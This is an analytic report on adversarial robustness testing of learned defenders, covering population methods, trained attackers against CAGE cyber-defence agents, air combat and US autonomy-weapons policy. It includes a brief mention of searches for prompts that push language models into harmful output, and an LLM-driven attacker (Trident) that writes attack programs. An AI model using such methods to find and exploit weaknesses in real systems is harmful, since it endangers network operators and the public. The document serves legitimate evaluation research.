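A population needs its own measures because the member that is best on average may add little to it, while the weakest may be the only one that beats a certain defender. Balduzzi and colleagues compare two populations by the equilibrium payoff when each side chooses its best mixture of members. Against all three defenders, R1 and R3 together score 0.367, adding R2 raises the score to 0.5, and R4 alone scores 0.6. Adding an attacker never lowers a population's score, and adding a copy of an existing member doesn't change it. The ranking still depends on the opposing population. If B1 is the only defender, R1 and R3 together score 0.9 and R4 scores 0.6.

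Population exploitability measures how far a population is from containing an equilibrium. It is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve against every opponent in the full game. In round 3, the mixture that Blue took from the table had a worst case of 0.767. The same two defenders in the opposite proportions, two-thirds B1 and one-third B3, have a worst case of 0.633. Blue's population exploitability is therefore 0.033, compared with an exploitability of 0.167 for the mixture it chose. Most of the 0.167 came from the weights Blue took from the table rather than from a lack of better defenders.

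This also explains why PSRO's progress can look erratic. Bighashdel and colleagues note that the exploitability of the table's equilibrium can rise from round to round, in the worst case until the last one. A population's exploitability, however, cannot rise when it gains a member, because the new member can be given zero probability. Zhang and colleagues use this measure to decide which policy to add. They train several candidates against different mixtures, estimate the population's exploitability with each one included, and keep the one that lowers it most. The estimate requires training opponents from outside the population, so a weak opponent will make the population seem less exploitable than it is.

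Effective diversity, another of Balduzzi and colleagues' measures, counts the different ways in which good policies beat each other. For a game in which all policies can play one another, it is

Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(aᵢⱼ, 0),

summed over all pairs, where pᵢ is policy i's weight in the equilibrium mixture and aᵢⱼ is its average payoff against policy j. Rock, paper and scissors have weights of one-third each and three winning pairings worth 1, so their effective diversity is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. A population with one dominant policy scores zero, however many losing policies it contains.

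High diversity doesn't guarantee good coverage. Balduzzi and colleagues designed a version of PSRO to increase effective diversity by training policies only against equilibrium opponents that they beat or tie. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) describes a game that adds a fourth strategy to rock, paper and scissors. Starting from any of the original three, this version of PSRO finds the other two and stops, although the fourth would win an average of 2/5 against them.

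### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. It repeatedly alters a stored solution at random and saves the result if it fills an empty cell or beats the solution already there. Researchers already use this approach to collect varied prompts that make language models produce harmful content, but those searches usually hold the target model fixed.

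*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) searches both sides in turn. In each generation, one side evolves a collection of policies against 50 frozen opponents, and the algorithm then selects 50 of those policies for the other side to face. The original version chose policies whose games looked different, using an image-recognition network to compare pictures of the games. But how a game looks depends on both players, so the chosen policies may not be varied even when the pictures are.

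The new version first runs a tournament in which all 1,000 stored policies play the 50 previous opponents. For each policy, it ranks the opponents from easiest to hardest. It sorts the policies into 50 groups with similar rankings, then takes the policy with the best average result from each group. R1 and R3 would land in different groups, because R1 does best against B2 and R3 does best against B1.

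Anne and colleagues tested four selection methods on Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase with two players on each side. They ran each method 20 times per game, with 1.5 million evaluations per run. The tournament method based on rankings had the highest win rates in all three games. In the cat-and-mouse game, its best cat beat 57% of all the mice, compared with 42% for the original method, which chooses policies by appearance, and 40% for random selection.

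Two of their six measures are especially useful for testing a frozen target. "Robustness" is the best worst-case result that any single member of a population achieves. "Expertise" is the population's worst result when it uses its best member against each opponent. For R1, R2 and R3 in the invented game, robustness is 0.1, because each attacker has a defender that stops it 90% of the time. Expertise is 0.9, because every defender has an attacker that gets through 90% of the time. The equilibrium payoff always lies between the two, and here it is 0.5. Since an evaluator knows which target it is testing, expertise is the relevant measure.

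The cats' expertise was 0.81 on a scale where anything above 0.5 means a catch. For every mouse in the tournament, at least one of the 50 cats caught it within about 1.9 of the 5 seconds allowed. With the original method, the cats' expertise was 0.47, so some mouse escaped every cat. Anne and colleagues also measured how many kinds of challenge each population covered, and found that populations with higher coverage were not better at countering opponents.

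This search gives an evaluator a broad collection of attacks, which can expose several weaknesses, whereas a single trained adversary would keep exploiting one. It also requires more games and produces weaker individual attackers. Comparing all the populations for one game took a tournament of 16 million pairings, and the policies were tiny neural networks in simple games. Anne and colleagues doubt that selection needs the full tournament. An evaluator can also train the most promising attackers in the collection further.

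### Fresh exploiters in Street Fighter

The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* tested whether population methods produce policies that are hard to exploit.

The experiments in the thesis used Street Fighter II, with the same character on both sides. Five methods trained agents that saw only the screen and could perform special moves with a single command. Two methods trained a pair of agents directly against each other, in one case with the two sides learning at different speeds. The other three were fictitious self-play, PSRO and a league.

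For each method, the researchers froze the policy with the highest Elo rating and trained a new opponent against it with PPO until the opponent stopped improving. The table gives results for policies playing on the left and right of the screen.

| Method | Training steps, left side | Highest Elo, left / right | New opponent's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 46 million | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
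| PPO at two speeds | 51 million | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 million | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 million | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's left-hand policy was rated 600 Elo points above independent PPO's, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of about 97% between comparable opponents. It had also trained for 14 times as many steps. Yet new opponents beat it 94% of the time, almost as often as they beat independent PPO's left-hand policy (96%). They beat the league's right-hand policy slightly more often than independent PPO's.

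A policy trained only against the game's built-in fighter lost 99% of the time on both sides. The thesis concludes that training against other learners can improve robustness, but the improvement is small, and the gaps between most of the methods are no larger than the variation across the three seeds. Population training clearly made some policies generally stronger, but there is little evidence that it made them harder to exploit. Recording how long each opponent took to reach a 50% win rate might have revealed a benefit not visible in the final win rates. People also beat the trained policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as guarding and then kicking low at the right moment.

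### The mixture and the policy in use

The Street Fighter results don't show that PSRO's mixture was exploitable, because each new opponent faced a single policy taken from the population. PSRO aims to make the mixture robust but doesn't guarantee that each policy in it is robust alone. In the invented game, the equal mixture of defenders has a worst case of 0.6, while each defender in it has a worst case of 0.9. A developer who measures the mixture and then installs only B1 hasn't tested the system in use.

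If the software draws a defender at random in every episode and keeps the choice secret, the mixture can be the target. The evaluator should then freeze the whole arrangement, including the random draw, and train an attacker against it. An attacker that can identify the defender early in an episode and switch tactics may do better than 60%, so the test has to let Red adapt during play.

Drawing a defender once and keeping it is much less safe. Suppose an operator picks one of the three at random and leaves it in place for repeated attacks. Red can start with R1, which succeeds half the time on average. If R1 succeeds, the defender is most likely B2, so Red uses R1 again and succeeds 71% of the time. If R1 fails, the defender is most likely B1, so Red switches to R3 and succeeds 61% of the time. Red's second attack therefore succeeds 66% of the time on average, above the mixture's limit of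 60%. With enough attempts, Red can identify the defender and succeed 90% of the time.

If the operator can field only one fixed policy, the population supplies candidates and training opponents. The evaluator should train a new attacker against each serious candidate and compare the candidates' worst cases, since a candidate's weight in the equilibrium mixture doesn't show how badly it can lose. Here B1, B2 and B3 would tie with a worst case of 0.9, and the developer would do better to train a new defender against all four attackers than to choose one of these three.

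## What tests of cyber defenders and combat agents have found

Nobody can train learned cyber defenders against live intrusions on a working network, so almost all the evidence about them comes from simulators. The CAGE challenges are the most widely used. In CAGE Challenge 4, a team of five Blue agents defends a simulated network for 500 steps. The team loses points when simulated users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action, so scores are negative. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593.

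The public leaderboard ranks 14 entries by their average score against one scripted attacker, which draws each action from a fixed table of probabilities. None of the top four teams released code, so later researchers compare their work with two defenders that anyone can run, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP, which came fifth with −193.68, uses a neural network that treats the computer network as a graph. H-MARL Expert, released after the challenge, divides the defence into subtasks, and its published score of −129.53 would have put it third.

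### A stronger attacker written by hand

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit from November 2026, tested both defenders against a second attacker, called Wrecker. Wrecker has the same actions as the standard attacker but different priorities, which the auditors set by hand, with no training or search. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against Wrecker as against the standard attacker. Over 100 episodes, KEEP's average score fell from −187.32 to −1115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from −136.43 to −842.76.

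A best response would do at least as much damage as Wrecker did, and probably much more. The auditors ran milder versions of Wrecker that differ in a single setting, and KEEP's score was still falling at the highest value of that setting they tried.

| Wrecker's setting | 4% | 16% | 32% | 48% | 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP's average score | −325 | −539 | −773 | −928 | −1,116 |

Adding more scripted attackers would not have revealed the problem. The auditors ran KEEP against eight others, and it scored between −99 and −206. Seven of the eight did less damage than the standard attacker. Even with all nine varied scripts, an evaluator would have seen a worst score of −206, less than a fifth of the loss that Wrecker caused.

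H-MARL Expert did better than KEEP against both the standard attacker and Wrecker, so these results don't show the kind of reversal that produces cycles. Testing against the standard attacker ranked the two defenders correctly but was a very poor guide to how badly either could lose.

More training against Wrecker helped only a little. The auditors continued KEEP's training against it in three separate runs, which improved its average score by 26, 72 and 109 points. Even the largest gain is less than a tenth of the loss. When they trained and tested against the 32% version, one run gained 70 points and the other two lost 52 and 124. They kept KEEP's original learning rates, so a different training setup might do better.

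### Noise and hidden charges in the score

CAGE 4's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the defender's own choices. KEEP draws its actions at random from learned probabilities, so the same test gives a different score each time. To measure this, the auditors ran KEEP on the same 100 network scenarios four times with different seeds for its choices. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between runs of the same scenario and 21.03 points between scenarios. The share of the variance due to KEEP's own choices, and to the events they set off, is therefore

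59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%.

A few extreme scenarios account for part of this. Without the five most variable ones, the share is 72%.

An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. That is small enough to distinguish KEEP from H-MARL Expert, which are 51 points apart, and Wrecker's effect is far too large to be noise. But the top two leaderboard entries are only 4.65 points apart, so if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, their order could easily be due to chance. The −842.76 for H-MARL Expert against Wrecker was the best of six such averages, whose mean was −883.

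The way a defender picks its actions also has to stay fixed across tests. With the same network weights, KEEP's score against the standard attacker fell from −187 to −552 when it always took its most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

The simulator deducts one point whenever Blue orders a machine restored, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. Against the standard attacker, this penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so most of that gap reflects how often each defender restores machines. Against Wrecker, the penalty is only 7% of KEEP's loss and 5% of H-MARL Expert's, so nearly all of the extra loss is real damage to the network.

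The simulator deducts the point even when it silently discards an order because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. Both defenders normally check for this. With the check switched off, H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions in all 100 episodes, but its score fell from −136 to −282.

The simulator discards the attacker's orders in the same way, but without a penalty. The auditors did not measure how much this matters. A learned adversary that never checks whether it is busy could waste many of its moves, which would make the target look safer than it is.

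Published comparisons rarely give enough detail to allow for such problems. In five tables that compare CAGE 4 defenders or attackers, the auditors looked for the exact software version, sampling method, spread of results, scoring rule, scenario and attacker. No table gives all of these. One compares a team of seven agents with teams of five. Another reports that 61% of KEEP's recovery actions were correct without defining "correct". For KEEP's restore orders, the auditors got 46% under one definition and 72% under another. All three tables that rank defenders give results against only the standard attacker.

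Comparing two training methods also requires several trained copies of each defender. The auditors repaired faults in KEEP's training program, then retrained KEEP from scratch with three seeds. The copies scored −317, −219 and −190, a spread of 127 points, which is more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

### Trident's trained attacker

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, trained a separate attacker against each frozen defender. A language model with seven billion parameters read a summary of earlier attacks and proposed a strategy, which a second model turned into a program. The simulator ran the program and scored it from a log of successes and failures. Training then made the first model more likely to propose the better strategies in each group of eight.

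For comparison, Masukawa and colleagues trained an attacker against each defender with PPO, which chooses one action at a time. They tested every attacker over 500 episodes in each of three runs.

| Defender | Standard attacker | PPO attacker | Trident attacker | Increase in loss, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
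| A second H-MARL defender | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL, a simpler team of agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |

Losses increased by 628% on average, so defenders lost about seven times as many points as they did against the standard attacker. The percentages depend heavily on each defender's starting score. The second H-MARL defender lost 1,301 extra points and H-MARL Expert lost 717, but H-MARL Expert's percentage increase is much larger because it had lost fewer points against the standard attacker.

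The PPO results show that a failed attack can make a defender look more robust than it is. PPO had 4 million simulator steps against each defender, 3.3 times as many as Trident, yet it increased losses by only 36% on average. Against the second H-MARL defender, it did a third as much damage as the standard script. An evaluator who had trained only the PPO attacker would have concluded that this defender was about as robust as KEEP and missed a loss seven times as large.

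However, Trident isn't always stronger than PPO. In CyberWheel, another network simulator, the defender scored 4,575 against the standard attacker, 36 against Trident and −66 against PPO.

Trident's results are also lower bounds on the damage a best response would do, and there is good evidence that a best response to H-MARL Expert would do more. Wrecker, an untrained attacker, averaged −883 over six runs against this defender, slightly worse for Blue than Trident's −850. The auditors wrote Wrecker in the format Trident's language model uses for its strategies, so Trident could have proposed it. Against KEEP, Trident did nearly twice as much damage as Wrecker, although the two were tested on different copies of KEEP.

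Masukawa and colleagues' own experiments include a stronger attack on H-MARL Expert. When they removed the step that lets the second model correct faulty code, three training runs gave scores of −646, −741 and −1,358. They treat the last as an outlier and prefer the full version because its results are more consistent. Consistency is a sensible criterion for judging a training method, but to estimate H-MARL Expert's worst case, an evaluator should take the attacker that reached −1,358 and test it again on fresh episodes.

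The search was also narrow. In CAGE 4, Trident changes only some of the standard attacker's decision rules, and all the Red agents run the same program. The language models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Much of the weakness was easy to find, since even without training, the same seven-billion-parameter model increased losses by 183% on average, counting only the programs that ran successfully.

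Trident's training reward comes from the attack log instead of the defender's loss. In CAGE 4, Red's reward was closely related to Blue's score, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.94. In CyberWheel, the same approach failed at first because the simulator rewarded Red for hitting decoys and Blue for fooling Red. Red learned to hit decoys repeatedly, and both sides' rewards rose. Masukawa and colleagues had to add a penalty for hitting decoys before training produced an attacker that harmed the defender.

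### Double oracle in UK defence research

CAGE Challenge 2, an earlier and simpler challenge, has a single Blue agent. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that its score is the sum of the rewards against three scripted attackers in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Testing against several known scripts encourages developers to prepare for those scripts. The winners of the first CAGE challenge trained a separate policy against each of two attackers, then a third policy to choose between them. A defender built this way may have no good response to an attacker that resembles neither.

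The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded work by BAE Systems and its partners that took a different approach. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) used double oracle, training each side's approximate best responses with deep reinforcement learning. Because this training takes a lot of computation, they added intermediate rewards designed to speed it up without changing which policies are best. They also let several learning algorithms each propose a response in the same round, which reduces the dependence on any one algorithm.

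The project's main results appear on a poster by Ian Miles of Frazer-Nash Consultancy. In *AI vs. AI*, Miles defines exploitability as the extra payoff Red gets by switching from its current attacks to the hardest ones for Blue that training can find.

| Simulator | How Red learned | Initial exploitability | Final exploitability | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 | 132% |
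| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 | 81% |

The two simulators use different reward scales, so only the changes within each row are meaningful. In both simulators, Red gained much less from a new round of training at the end of the process than at the beginning. That is what double oracle should achieve, and it is some evidence that the defenders became harder to exploit.

But this definition measures Red's gain over its current attacks, not over the game value, so it can understate exploitability when those attacks are already good. In the second round of the invented double oracle example, Blue had only B1 and Red already had R3, which gets through 90% of the time. Red could gain nothing by switching, so B1's exploitability would be zero under Miles's definition, but its true exploitability is 0.3 because a better Blue side could hold Red to 60%. A small gain for Red shows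 that the two sides are near an equilibrium only if Blue also has little to gain from switching.

Miles interprets a result of zero or less as a sign that Red could not find a best response, which was the project's goal. But an exact best response could never do worse than the attacks Red already had, so the −12.50 must partly reflect weak training or sampling error, and the "132% reduction" cannot be taken literally.

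The poster reports no margin of error and no check on the strength of the final attackers, such as training them for longer or testing whether they find a planted weakness. The result could therefore come from a robust defence or from PPO failing to find a good attack, as happened against the second H-MARL defender in CAGE 4. The most useful follow-up would be to freeze the final defence and test it against attackers trained with several methods, including one not used in the double oracle process.

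The final defence is also a mixture of agents, each used in proportion to its equilibrium weight, so the mixture's exploitability doesn't apply to any one agent in it.

Faults in the simulator add further uncertainty to the CAGE 2 figures. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several of Blue's actions in CAGE 2, including some of its decoys, do not work as intended, and that these bugs probably influenced the strategies defenders learned. A best response to a defender may also exploit the bugs. Repeating the final attacks in a corrected simulator would show how much the results depend on them.

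*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trains defenders by adversarial learning and uses four versions of the CAGE 2 scenario, one with the original attacker, two that each give the attacker one new action, and one that gives it both. The attacker's policy can act only on machines it has discovered, which keeps it from using information that a real intruder would lack. If using the new actions is optional, they cannot reduce the damage that a best response does, and they may increase it. A worst-case estimate from the original scenario may therefore overstate how safe the defender is in the extended ones.

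### Larger networks

Double oracle becomes harder to use as networks grow, because computing each best response means considering actions on every device. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, applied it to simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices. Their method, MetaDOAR, trains a small neural network to score the devices and lets the attacker or defender act only on the few that score highest. That number grows with the logarithm of the network's size, and in their experiments it was four for a network of 10,000. The method also stores its estimates of how good each action is, to avoid recalculating them.

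Ignoring most devices can make a best response worse, and Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a limit on the loss. Let Δ be the most value that a player can lose at any one decision because the method excluded the best action. If future rewards shrink by a factor γ at each step, the total loss is at most

Δ / (1 − γ).

The experiments use γ = 0.99, so the limit is 100Δ, and even a small error at each decision could add up to a large one. Calculating Δ would require knowing the value of the optimal policy, which the method is meant to approximate, so the theorem doesn't give an evaluator a usable margin of error. The proof also assumes perfect estimates of each action's value and leaves out errors from the stored estimates.

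MetaDOAR had the highest average payoff per device at every network size tested. At 10,000 devices it scored 0.010, compared with 0.006 for the same double oracle method without the filter. At 1,000 devices the figures were 0.140 and 0.070. Each result comes from only two random seeds. In the smallest networks, with 10 devices, MetaDOAR averaged 51.5 and its closest rival 50.0, each with a margin of more than ±20.

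These payoffs are hard to interpret as a measure of strength. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the game as zero-sum, but their graph of progress shows the average of the attacker's and defender's payoffs. That average would always be zero in a zero-sum game, so the recorded payoffs can't be the ones in the theory. A higher average could mean that either side did better, and it doesn't show that the defender is harder to exploit.

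The graph levels off after about three rounds, which the researchers interpret as convergence, but it would also level off if training had stopped finding better attacks. To tell which happened, an evaluator could freeze the final defender in a network of 10 or 50 devices and train an attacker that considers every device. If that attacker did much more damage than MetaDOAR's, the filter would be hiding important weaknesses. That result wouldn't settle the question for a large network, where the filter excludes a far greater share of devices.

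### Air combat and drones

The best-known tests of air-combat agents are contests between finished programs. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. The programs fought opponents supplied by the organisers and then one another in a round robin, and the top four went on to a knockout. Heron Systems won, and its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

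A round robin produces a payoff table, so it can reveal cycles among the entrants. But every entrant had finished training, and none had trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of the winner. The five wins in five fights against the pilot are also less decisive than they look. They are compatible with a true win rate as low as 55% at 95% confidence, and five fights give a person little time to find a weakness. KataGo had a strong record against top human players but still lost to an adversary trained to beat it.

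The simulated F-16 combat in *Temporal Action Representation Learning* has a similar limitation, because its opponents had finished training before the tested agents began. Neither these results nor the AlphaDogfight scores include an estimate of how the agents would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat them, so the worst case remains almost entirely unmeasured.

Population training only partly tests an agent's strength. Researchers have used PSRO, a population training method, for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. But the opponents that PSRO trains become part of the agent's training, so a high win rate against them shows only that the agent has learned to handle attacks it has already met. A separate test has to start after the agent is frozen, with a new opponent whose results never feed back into the agent's training.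 Jiang's drone-swarm study ran such a test but didn't establish that the new opponents had trained long enough.

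## From a simulated score to a claim about a real opponent

An evaluator can train a strong attacker against a frozen drone or network defender, but only inside a simulator, and only with the abilities and goals that the evaluator gives it. Real enemies do not lend their systems for testing. A measured worst case therefore depends on how the simulator S works, which Red policies A the permitted actions allow, and which payoff u counts as Red's success. With these written out,

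exploitability(b) = max over r in A of u_S(b, r) − v,

where the game value v depends on S, A and u as well. A change in any of them can change the score of an unchanged target.

### How each assumption can mislead

In the game with two servers, Red's best response is to scan first, which wins 81% of the time if the scan is 90% accurate and Blue notices 10% of scans. If Blue noticed 30% of scans on the real network, scanning would win only 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. Red would do better to attack server B without scanning, which would win 70% of the time, so the simulated 81% would be too high. If Blue never noticed scans, Red would win 90% of the time by scanning, and the simulated figure would be too low.

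Training tends to find any simulator fault that favours Red, because it reinforces whatever wins. One Go adversary, for example, won because of how the simulator scored dead stones. A fault that hampers Red makes the target look safer, as may happen when CybORG silently discards an attacker's orders.

The effect of errors in the action set is easier to predict. Because Red can ignore an extra action, including an impossible manoeuvre can only raise the worst case, and omitting a real tactic can only lower it. If the simulator let Red watch Blue set up the decoy, Red would win every time. If the programmers had left out the scan, the worst case would appear to be 70%.

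Exploitability doesn't follow this rule, because new actions also change the game value. B1's worst case in the invented table is 0.9 with or without R4. But adding R4 raises the game value from 0.5 to 0.6, so B1's exploitability falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Someone who compared only the exploitability figures would think B1 had improved.

The payoff depends on what the evaluator decides to value. In *Game Theory in defence applications*, Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2021) find that payoffs in military models usually depend on the value of targets, the value of resources and the priority of objectives. Some models of terrorism also count the effect on public mood, which is hard to express in the same units as damage to a building.

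A different payoff can change which attacker is most dangerous. R3 gets past B1 90% of the time and R4 60%. If each success by R3 shuts the network for one hour and each success by R4 shuts it for four, R3 causes 0.9 hours of downtime per attack on average and R4 causes 2.4. A payoff can also reward Red for something harmless. CAGE 4 has an unlisted penalty for restoring machines, so an attacker could raise its score just by provoking needless restores.

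### Testing the assumptions

One check is to replay the frozen attacker and target in a second simulator, preferably one written by a different team. The target may do worse there simply because it trained in the first simulator, so the replay also needs a scripted attacker for comparison. If the learned attack still works, a fault in one simulator is a less likely explanation for its success, though the two simulators may share code. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* limits its conclusions to CAGE 4 and makes no claim about simulators that don't share CybORG's controller, the part that discards orders.

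A drop in the success rate is harder to interpret. Suppose Blue notices 30% of scans in the second simulator. The old attacker would still scan, so its success rate would fall to 63%, but a newly trained attacker would reach 70%. The drop shows that the attack depends on something that differs between the simulators. To estimate the worst case in the second simulator, the evaluator has to train a new attacker there.

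Experts can also review episodes that Red won. They need a record of what the simulator did, which may differ from what the agents ordered. CAGE 4's evaluation script saves neither the reward nor the true state of the network at each step, so the CAGE 4 auditors had to build their own recorder.

If experts review 30 randomly chosen wins and find no impossible manoeuvres, up to about 10% of all wins could still rely on one, at 95% confidence. If they reject 6 of the 30 and Red's measured success rate was 75%, about 60% of all episodes were legitimate wins. That figure understates what Red could do, because an attacker that couldn't use those manoeuvres would have tried something else. The evaluator should fix the fault in the simulator and train Red again. Reviewers who reject a manoeuvre should have to name the physical or technical rule it breaks, because a real weakness can look as absurd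 as KataGo's.

When nobody knows Red's real abilities, the evaluator can repeat the calculation across a plausible range of abilities. The table gives Red's best possible success rate in the two-server game.

| Chance that Blue notices a scan | Scan right 80% of the time | Scan right 90% of the time | Scan always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

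If Blue notices 30% of scans, Red gains nothing by scanning, so the scan's accuracy doesn't matter. The evaluator should therefore find out how often Blue notices scans before measuring how accurate they are. In a large simulator, each cell would need a newly trained attacker.

Red's priorities can matter as much as its abilities. In CAGE 4, Wrecker did about six times as much damage as the standard attacker, and the two differ only in their priorities. When Wrecker has ordinary user access to a machine in a part of the network it hasn't yet mapped, it tries to take full control 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard attacker. Once it has full control there, it chooses to explore further 5% of the time, compared with 50%.

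### Is the worst case the right test?

The case for worst-case testing is that a capable opponent will look for weaknesses. In a letter about the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to deliberately cause incidents. An incident could lead an ally to restrict US bases or overflights, so an enemy could gain from it without winning a battle. That possible gain is a motive to search for weaknesses, and the attack on KataGo shows that a search can succeed against a system with an excellent record.

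The opposing argument is that an evaluator's attacker may practise against the frozen target for millions of episodes, while a real intruder may get only a handful of attempts before someone notices. The target may also change in the meantime. Designing a system against an attacker with unlimited practice can make it worse at handling the attackers it will actually meet.

The invented table shows how that caution can let more attacks through. If the real attacker always uses R1, B1 lets it through 10% of the time and the equal mixture of defenders 50%. Against an attacker that finds the best response, B1 lets it through 90% of the time and the mixture 60%. B1 is therefore the better choice unless the chance of meeting such an attacker exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. The disagreement is partly about this probability, which no simulator can supply. It is also about stakes, because one successful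 attack may do far more harm than blocking many others prevents.

Restricted access often protects a system less than it seems. An enemy can capture a drone, steal software or practise on a similar product that shares its weaknesses, as Leela Zero shared KataGo's. Restricted access offers more protection when outsiders cannot copy the system, it records every attempted attack and its developers replace it often. Even then, the unrestricted test is worth running first, because it gives the most accurate estimate of how badly the system can lose. Tests with restricted attackers can then show how easily an enemy could cause that loss.

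### Attackers with limited access

An evaluator can limit how many times Red tries the target, what Red knows about it, or how much computing power Red uses. The result is a worst case over attackers within those limits.

Suppose Red has already built R1 to R4 but doesn't know how well any of them works against B1. It tries each one a few times, then uses the most successful for the attack that matters, choosing at random if there is a tie. With no trials, it succeeds 52.5% of the time on average. One trial of each attack raises this to 70%, and five of each raise it to 84%, close to the 90% it would reach with unlimited trials. Twenty trials are enough here because Red has only four attacks to compare and built them all beforehand. If the defender raises the alarm after one failed attempt, Red may not be able to complete even four trials.

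A capable opponent would prepare on stand-ins, then use its few attempts on the real system to choose among attacks that already work on those. Stopping an ordinary training run after 20 episodes would not reproduce this attacker, because Red would still be a beginner. The evaluator should therefore train Red against many other defenders without limit and count only its contacts with the target.

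Limits on what Red knows about the target work in a similar way. Red might train against last year's version of the target, or against a network that imitates it, and face the real target only in the final test. The choice of limits can change the conclusion. For example, training protected Anthony and colleagues' Diplomacy agents against the few-shot adversary but not against the strongest one.

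### Restricted Nash responses

A restricted Nash response, which poker researchers introduced in 2007, lets a developer prepare partly for one expected opponent and partly for every possible one. Li and Huang describe it as the solution to a modified game in which the opponent must follow an assumed policy with probability p and otherwise plays freely. At p = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the assumed policy.

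If Blue expects R1, it chooses the mixture of defenders that minimises

p × (R1's success rate) + (1 − p) × (the worst case).

| Blue's policy | Weights on B1, B2, B3 | R1's success rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 60% |
| Restricted response, p above 0 and below 1/3 | 7/12, 1/12, 1/3 | 30% | 60% |
| Restricted response, p from 1/3 to 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 23% | 63% |
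| Restricted response, p above 2/3 | 1, 0, 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Half B1, half equal mixture | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 30% | 70% |

Even a small p improves on the equal mixture. R4 keeps the worst case at 60% or more whatever Blue does, so Blue can favour B1 somewhat without raising the worst case. At p = 0.5, Blue accepts a slightly higher worst case and stops R1 more than three-quarters of the time.

Playing B1 half the time and the equal mixture otherwise works less well. It lets R1 through 30% of the time, the same as the restricted response with a small p, but its worst case is 70% instead of 60%. Li and Huang found a similar difference in experiments on three games, where a method that mixed a best response with equilibrium play in this way exceeded the permitted exploitability by factors of 14, 4.4 and 10.

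They also report that the compromise can work well. Against one Leduc poker opponent that strayed from equilibrium in many small ways, p = 0.5 gave 46% of a best response's extra winnings with 6% of its exploitability. The figures varied considerably between opponents. A wrong or incomplete model of the opponent can also lead to losses. A method that went straight to a best response against its partial model lost 0.66 chips per hand to one opponent it was supposed to exploit. Li and Huang's own method therefore calculates the exploitability of each new strategy before using it and rejects any that exceeds a set limit. This calculation requires a game small enough to solve.

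An evaluator can score a frozen target with the same weighted sum. With R1 as the expected attacker and p = 0.9, B1 scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With p = 0.5, it scores 0.5. Since p is a guess about the enemy, the evaluator should publish the two unweighted scores, 0.1 and 0.9, along with the sum, so that readers can apply their own value of p.

### What US weapons policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not settle the dispute. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that the directive was last revised in January 2023. The White House ordered an update, due by early September, with annual reviews afterwards. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's reviews before development and before fielding as current. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text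 by early December.

The 2023 text of the Department of Defense directive requires realistic tests during development and under operational conditions, including analysis of unexpected behaviour. Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that it has been tested under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". The standard of testing must match the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. The armed services must also design AI-enabled weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

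None of this requires a learned adversary, an estimate of the worst case or a minimum success rate. The glossary doesn't define "adaptive adversary", so a human team that changes its tactics between trials could qualify, and perhaps a script that reacts to the weapon could too. The directive makes one senior official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it sets no thresholds itself.

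The requirement that enemy countermeasures be "realistic and practicable" excludes wins that depend on a simulator fault or an impossible manoeuvre. People could disagree about whether a countermeasure is practicable if it takes four million practice runs to find, so both sides of the worst-case dispute could cite the phrase.

The directive also affects the choice of payoff. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and it rules out doing this by never engaging a target. Evidence for the directive's purposes would therefore need both an attacker trained to make a drone miss its objective and one trained to make the drone fire on the wrong people, since they test for different failures.

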